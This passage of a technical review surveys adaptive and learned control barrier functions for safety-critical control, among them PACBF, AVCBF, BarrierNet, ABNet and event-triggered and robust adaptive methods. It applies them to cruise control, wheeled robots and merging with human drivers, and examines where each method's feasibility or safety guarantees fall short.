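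The feasibility proof does not rule this out. According to the proof, the QP must be feasible because the PACBF constraint excludes no safe control law and one still exists. But the QP minimizes its objective at one instant, and nothing in the proof ensures that it chooses the law that remains safe later. In the published PACBF simulations, that choice depends largely on the weights. Departures from the penalty targets are weighted more than 80,000 times as heavily as braking effort, so the QP favors braking over raising the penalties. This weighting is sensible, but it is a tuning choice that the theorem does not cover.

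### Multiplying the safety function instead

Xiao and Belta later criticized the PACBF themselves in *Auxiliary-Variable Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Systems* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2023), written with Shuo Liu of Boston University. They object to the number of extra constraints, which grows with the relative degree. In the cruise example, they count barrier conditions that keep p₁ and p₂ non-negative, another that caps p₁, and a CLF that pulls p₁ to its target. It isn't obvious how to choose the cap and the target. They also object to the overshoot near the minimum gap.

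Critics also object that p₁(t)α₁(b) is not a class K function of b, since it can fall while b rises if p₁ drops fast enough. They conclude that ψ₁ ≥ 0 may not guarantee b ≥ 0. That conclusion is too strong in continuous time, because the exponential bound above holds for any p₁ with a finite integral. The concern is more serious between time steps, where a rapidly changing p₁ can compromise safety before the next QP is solved.

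Their alternative, the auxiliary-variable adaptive CBF (AVCBF), multiplies the safety function itself by a positive variable a₁(t). With ψ₀ = a₁b and a linear class K function with factor k₁,

ψ₁ = a₁[db/dt + (k₁ + (da₁/dt)/a₁)b].

The growth rate of a₁ now replaces the penalty, which is in effect p₁ = k₁ + (da₁/dt)/a₁. Because a₁ is positive, a₁b ≥ 0 exactly when b ≥ 0. The class K function stays fixed. The method requires an HOCBF to keep a₁ positive, but a₁ needs no upper bound or CLF. Holding a₁ at 1 gives the ordinary HOCBF. For higher relative degrees, the designer can multiply each later function by another such variable, though fewer may be enough.

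On the cruise problem with a limit of 0.23g, the AVCBF and the PACBF both kept the car safe. The AVCBF braked more smoothly, and Liu and colleagues could make it brake earlier for weaker brakes by changing one number in the QP's cost, the target value for the auxiliary input. The comparison depends on tuning, however, since the 2022 article had already shown how to reduce the PACBF's overshoot. Even with the AVCBF, the QP became infeasible at 25.3 s in one run with large class K factors and very weak brakes, because the car had too little distance left to brake.

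In *Auxiliary-Variable Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025) add a theorem that the QP has a solution at every state where ψₘ₋₁ is positive, provided the auxiliary inputs have positive coefficients. They acknowledge that satisfying the last constraint does not by itself keep ψₘ₋₁ non-negative, because the auxiliary inputs can grow without bound, and that the PACBF has the same weakness. They therefore assume in their safety theorem that ψₘ₋₁ stays non-negative.

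They use this assumption as a test for automatic tuning. When ψₘ₋₁ falls below a small threshold, the algorithm goes back a set number of time steps, adjusts the target for the auxiliary input by gradient ascent to raise the minimum of ψₘ₋₁, and reruns the interval. A real vehicle cannot rerun an interval, so its controller would have to do this on a predicted trajectory, which brings back some of the look-ahead that the one-step QP was meant to avoid.

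In the hardest test, a vehicle started 3 m from the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 1 m and headed straight for the centre at 2 m/s. With both class K factors at 10, the HOCBF and an AVCBF with one auxiliary variable became infeasible at 1.2 s. In the AVCBF run, ψ₁ was negative then. Adding a second auxiliary variable prevented the infeasibility, as did automatic tuning with only one variable, which went back to 0.4 s and revised the targets from there. Both versions also reached the destination from starting points 2 and 2.5 m from the centre.

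The 2025 version can also handle controls that appear after different numbers of differentiations. In another example, the driving force appears in the second derivative of b, and the steering input, an angular acceleration, appears only in the third. An ordinary HOCBF stops at the second derivative, so it cannot steer around the obstacle. Liu and colleagues multiply b by the sum of a₁, the speed and the turning rate. Both controls then appear after one differentiation, and the vehicle reaches its destination from three starting points.

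### Adapting the model

PACBFs, RACBFs and AVCBFs adapt the constraint and leave the model of the car as it is. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, use "adaptive" in the older control theory sense, where the controller updates an estimate of unknown model parameters, such as a robot's mass, while the system runs. The set of states counted as safe may change with the estimate, and the safety guarantee requires assumptions about the initial estimation error.

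In the cruise simulations, the QP receives the current braking limit at every time step, even while the tyres are slipping. On a slippery road, a PACBF can respond to a limit of 0.2g only if another system in the car has measured it. If the QP still uses 0.4g, its solution may require braking that the tyres cannot deliver, and the changing penalties do not correct this error.

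## Learned controllers and inaccurate models

The invariance theorem applies to any Lipschitz continuous controller that satisfies the constraint, however the designer obtained it. A neural network can therefore drive the car if a QP checks its output. In this arrangement, known as a safety filter, the network proposes a control u_net and the QP returns the nearest control that the constraints allow:

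minimize |u − u_net|², subject to the HOCBF constraint and the control bounds.

When the car travels at 24 m/s with a margin of 19 m and p = 1, the constraint is u ≤ −1.22. If the network outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter makes the car brake at 1.22 m/s² instead. It leaves a braking command of 2 m/s² unchanged.

With several controls, write the constraint as Gu + c ≥ 0. If u_net violates it and the control bounds do not interfere, the solution is

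u = u_net − Gᵀ(Gu_net + c)/|G|².

The filter changes each control in proportion to its coefficient in G, so a wheeled robot heading straight for the obstacle can again only brake.

The safety proof holds no matter how badly the network drives, but the penalties in a plain filter are fixed. If they are too small, the filter overrides sensible driving long before there is any danger, and training the network cannot correct this.

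### Training through the quadratic program

*BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) made the QP the last layer of the network. The earlier layers take an observation z, such as the robot's state and destination, and output the proposed control and the penalties p₁(z), …, pₘ(z). The QP layer then solves for u. Training compares u with a reference controller's output and propagates the error back through all the layers. This requires the derivative of the QP's solution with respect to its inputs. Amos and Kolter (2017) had shown how to compute this derivative from the optimality conditions.

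For the car, u equals u_net in training examples where the constraint is inactive, so training corrects only the proposal. When the constraint is active, u = 2p(db/dt) + p²b, which does not depend on the proposal, so training corrects only the penalty p. The derivative of u with respect to p is 2(db/dt) + 2pb, or 17.8 in the example above, so raising p by 0.01 would permit 0.18 m/s² less braking.

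A BarrierNet provably keeps the system safe if the penalties are Lipschitz continuous functions of z. Smooth activation functions such as sigmoids ensure this continuity. A sigmoid also bounds the penalties, which can grow without limit in a PACBF, and the designer needs no auxiliary dynamics.

In the robot simulations, Xiao and colleagues depart from the theorem by setting the term b·dp₁/dt to zero. This term belongs in the constraint because p₁ varies. Without it, the constraint is too lax when p₁ is falling. For the car with a margin of 19 m, if p₁ fell by 0.1 per second, the constraint would require 1.9 m/s² too little braking.

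They trained a plain network, a network with a fixed-penalty filter, and a BarrierNet on 100 trajectories of a wheeled robot driving around an obstacle with a radius of 6 m to different destinations. The plain network hit the obstacle. The other two avoided it, even when it was larger than in training, and the BarrierNet stayed closer to the reference path. In a separate traffic-merging test, all ten trained BarrierNets kept the required headway of 1.8 s if their reference controller had stayed clear of that limit. If it had driven exactly at the limit, the headway could dip slightly below 1.8 s between time steps.

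*ABNet* (Xiao, Wang and Rus, 2024) combines several BarrierNets, called heads, by taking a weighted average of their controls. The heads may use different parts of the input, such as the left and right lane boundaries. The average is safe because the constraint is linear in u. For the car, each head k satisfies uₖ ≤ L + p₂,ₖψ₁, where L contains the terms that all heads share, so the average control satisfies the same inequality with p₂,ₖ replaced by its weighted average. This works only if the heads share p₁, since otherwise each would have its own ψ₁.

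They tested the controllers on steering past an obstacle in a driving simulator, with camera images as input:

| Controller | Crashed | Passed the obstacle | Safety theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 6% | 94% | No |
| Filter with fixed penalties | 4% | 39% | Yes |
| BarrierNet | 3% | 33% | Yes |
| ABNet | 0% | 100% | Yes |

Two of the controllers with a safety theorem still crashed. Xiao and colleagues blame badly learned barrier parameters, which made violations between time steps serious. The fixed filter and the BarrierNet also tended to brake in front of the obstacle instead of steering round it, which explains their low passing rates. ABNet never crashed, but this is an experimental result, because its theorem does not cover the time between steps either. The theorem also assumes only that b starts non-negative, whereas the HOCBF theorem behind it requires a start in the intersection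 of all the sets. According to the paper, the method also needs known dynamics, an accurate estimate of the state and known safety requirements.

### Learning where the program has a solution

A BarrierNet's QP can still be infeasible under the control bounds. The July 2026 tutorial, *Learning for feasible and safe control with control barrier functions*, uses learning to prevent this, with methods that Xiao, Belta and Cassandras first published in 2020 and 2023. It calls an unsafe set regular if the feasibility of the QPs does not depend on where the system starts, and gives a circle as an example. A rectangle is irregular for a wheeled robot, because going around a corner can take much more control than going around a curve.

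For regular sets, the tutorial adds a classifier to the parameterization method. The method labels each random parameter set by whether the QPs stayed feasible and trains the classifier on these labels. A barrier condition on the classifier's output then steers the search away from parameters the classifier classifies as infeasible.

The best parameters let the constraint begin to act 4.6 m from the circle the robot must not enter, compared with 5.0 m for the best random sample. The robot needs 4 m to stop at 2 m/s, so this distance could not be reduced much further. Plain gradient descent also reached 4.6 m. With 4,000 training samples, the guided search did better than gradient descent in 26.6% of test cases and worse in 24.0%, so the classifier added little.

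For irregular sets, the tutorial classifies states instead of parameters. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample positions, headings and speeds around an obstacle. Label a state feasible if the next QP has a solution or, for an irregular obstacle, if the next 60 all do.
2. Fit a function H that is non-negative for the feasible states. The tutorial uses a support vector machine, a standard classifier.
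3. Treat H ≥ 0 as another safety requirement and enforce it in the QP with its own HOCBF.
4. Sample again with the new constraint in place, and retrain.

Because H depends only on the position relative to the obstacle, the robot can reuse it for any obstacle of the same shape and size. After three rounds, the results were:

| Obstacle | Infeasible before | Infeasible after | States in final test | Classifier accuracy |
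|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 6.65% | 0.04% | 25,000 | 96.0% |
| Two overlapping circles | 8.11% | 0.04% | 100,000 | 92.5% |

(The first row also suggests that "regular" is a loose label, since feasibility depended on the starting state even around a circle.)

The accompanying theorem guarantees that a system that starts with H ≥ 0 stays feasible, but it assumes a classifier with 100% accuracy. If the classifier labels a feasible state infeasible, the robot only avoids a state it could have used, but the opposite error may let it enter a state where the QP has no solution, and the guarantee no longer holds. The 0.04% is about 10 states in the first test and 40 in the second. The theorem also assumes that some control satisfies the new constraint, which can itself conflict with the control bounds.

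In simulation, the robot drove to eight destinations among circular obstacles, and every QP was feasible. Around the overlapping circles, it usually reached its destination but sometimes took unreasonable detours. Parameter learning avoids such detours, but the robot can get stuck in the notch between the circles.

The tutorial also includes a hardware test in which an iRobot Create 2, a small wheeled robot, drove between obstacles on a 5 × 5 m field while a motion-capture system measured its position. The robot's speed measurements were noisy, so the researchers raised the braking limit in the QP from 0.5 to 0.7 m/s². The robot completed its route, but the higher limit makes the run weaker evidence that the learned constraint keeps the QP feasible under the original limits.

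### How a wrong model breaks the constraint

The terms f and g in the barrier condition ∇b·f + ∇b·g u + α(b) ≥ 0 come from the designer's model, and an HOCBF differentiates along that model again for each additional relative degree. If the model is wrong, the QP enforces an inequality that the real system may not satisfy.

Suppose the car in the running example drives down a 5% slope that the model leaves out. Gravity adds 0.49 m/s² to its acceleration, so d²b/dt² = −u − 0.49. When the constraint is active, the QP computes ψ₂ = 0, but the true value is −0.49. With p = 1, the peak braking required rises from 3.72 to 4.21 m/s², which exceeds the braking limit of 3.92 m/s², so the QP becomes infeasible.

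With p = 0.5, the QP stays feasible and the car ends up too close. The margin now follows

d²b/dt² + 2p(db/dt) + p²b = −0.49,

so it settles at −0.49/p², or −1.96 m. The car follows at 8 m instead of 10 m, and no solver reports an error. Smaller penalties, which make the QP easier to satisfy, also magnify this kind of model error.

### Solving again when the model drifts

At the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control in 2021, Xiao, Belta and Cassandras, in *Event-Triggered Safety-Critical Control for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, proposed running a simple model alongside the real system and correcting it from measurements. The model has a state x̄ that changes as f_a(x̄) + g_a(x̄)u, and the error is e = x − x̄. For relative degree one, the constraint becomes

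∇b·f_a(x̄) + ∇b·g_a(x̄)u + ∇b·ė + α(b(x̄ + e)) ≥ 0.

The term with ė corrects the model, so with exact measurements this is the true barrier condition. But the controller knows e and ė only up to the present. The designer therefore sets limits on the size of e, on the size of ė and on how far x̄ may move before the next solution. The QP uses the worst value that each term can take within these limits, so its control remains safe until one of three events occurs:

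- e reaches its limit;
- ė reaches its limit;
- x̄ has moved as far as the designer allows.

The controller then sets x̄ to the measured state, adds the latest ė to f_a and solves a new QP. On the slope, the first such update would add the missing 0.49 m/s² to the model. With wider limits, the controller solves fewer QPs but drives more cautiously.

Xiao and colleagues simulated cruise control with a drag force unknown to the controller. Random disturbances changed the rate of the gap by up to 2 m/s and the acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s², and the car received only 90 to 100% of the commanded force. The event-triggered controller kept both b and ψ₁ non-negative, while a controller that solved a QP every 0.1 s did not, even when it reset its model to the measured state. The event-triggered controller needed about half as many QPs, although each event also requires small optimizations to find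 the worst values. Its control signal varied a lot, but became smoother when they reduced the disturbances to a tenth of their original size.

The safety theorem requires the controller to detect every event as it happens. The simulated sensor took 20 readings a second, so a limit could be exceeded for up to 0.05 s before the controller detected it.

### Starting from the worst case

If the form of the model is right and only some constants are unknown, the controller can learn them. Cohen and Belta (2022), in *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, consider systems of the form

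ẋ = f(x) + Y(x)θ + g(x)u,

where θ contains the unknown constants, such as friction coefficients. They use the current estimate of θ in the HOCBF constraint and subtract a buffer large enough for the worst possible error. For the car on a slope of unknown steepness, this gives

u ≤ 2p(db/dt) + p²b − θ̂ − ν(t),

where θ̂ is the estimated effect of the slope and ν(t) is the buffer. If the true effect is between −0.49 and 0.49 m/s², ν starts at 0.98, because the estimate and the truth could be at opposite ends of the range.

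The controller stores short records of how the system moved and uses them to update the estimate. The buffer shrinks as

ν(t) = ν(0)·exp(−γ∫λ dt),

where γ is a learning rate and λ measures how informative the records are. It stays at zero until they contain information about every unknown constant. Friction, for example, leaves no trace while a robot stands still. Safety does not depend on the learning, since without informative records the buffer simply keeps its size.

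In one simulation, a robot with unknown friction had to pass two obstacles. The adaptive controller kept the robot safe and brought it to its target, and in the run with friction coefficients anywhere from 0 to 3, its estimates converged in just under 15 s. A controller with a constant buffer was also safe, but it drove the robot away from the target when the uncertainty was large. In the other simulation, a controller had to balance a pendulum without knowing gravity or damping. The barrier kept the pendulum within 45° of upright, whereas without it the pendulum tipped over before the controller had learned enough to balance it.

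The unknown part must not appear in the derivatives of b before the control does. An unknown slope meets this condition. An unknown speed of the car ahead does not, because it appears in the first derivative of the gap. The event-triggered method can handle that case, but it needs more measurements:

| | Event-triggered method | Robust adaptive HOCBF |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | The relative degree, and a rough model with the same relative degree | f, g and Y exactly, and a bounded range for θ |
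| Allowed to be unknown | The real dynamics, even if they change over time | Constant parameters |
| Measured during operation | The state and its derivatives, up to the relative degree | The state and the applied control |
| Tests | One simulated system | Two simulated systems |

### Humans as black boxes

Xiao, Li and colleagues extend the event-triggered method to traffic that includes human drivers in *Toward model-free safety-critical control with humans in the loop* (2024). By "model-free" they mean that the automated car has no model of the other vehicles. It still needs an adaptive model of itself, and they call removing that model too a promising future direction. The controller measures how the human's car moves, without trying to predict the driver's decisions, and solves a new QP when the measurements reach set limits.

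Xiao and colleagues regard measurement as the main difficulty. A requirement of relative degree two involves the other car's acceleration, and higher derivatives are extremely hard to measure in practice. They propose lowering the relative degree to one by making the required gap grow with the car's own speed, for example z ≥ 10 + 1.8v, much like the braking-distance requirement for cruise control. But at 13.89 m/s the required gap is 35 m instead of 10 m, and they acknowledge that the method can be too conservative.

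In a simulated merge of two cars, the event-triggered controller kept the required distance, while a controller that solved a QP every 0.02 s with an uncorrected model did not. The event-triggered car became overly cautious near the merging point, but tighter error limits made it less so. The simulation used an adaptive model of the other car, so it did not test the model-free version.

Even a model-free controller needs an assumption about how hard the driver ahead may brake. If both cars travel at 13.89 m/s, and the human's car can brake at 0.8g but the automated car only at 0.4g, the human's car stops in 12.3 m and the automated car in 24.6 m. If the distance between them exceeds the minimum gap by less than 12.3 m when the human brakes fully, the automated car will violate that gap, however quickly it solves the next QP.
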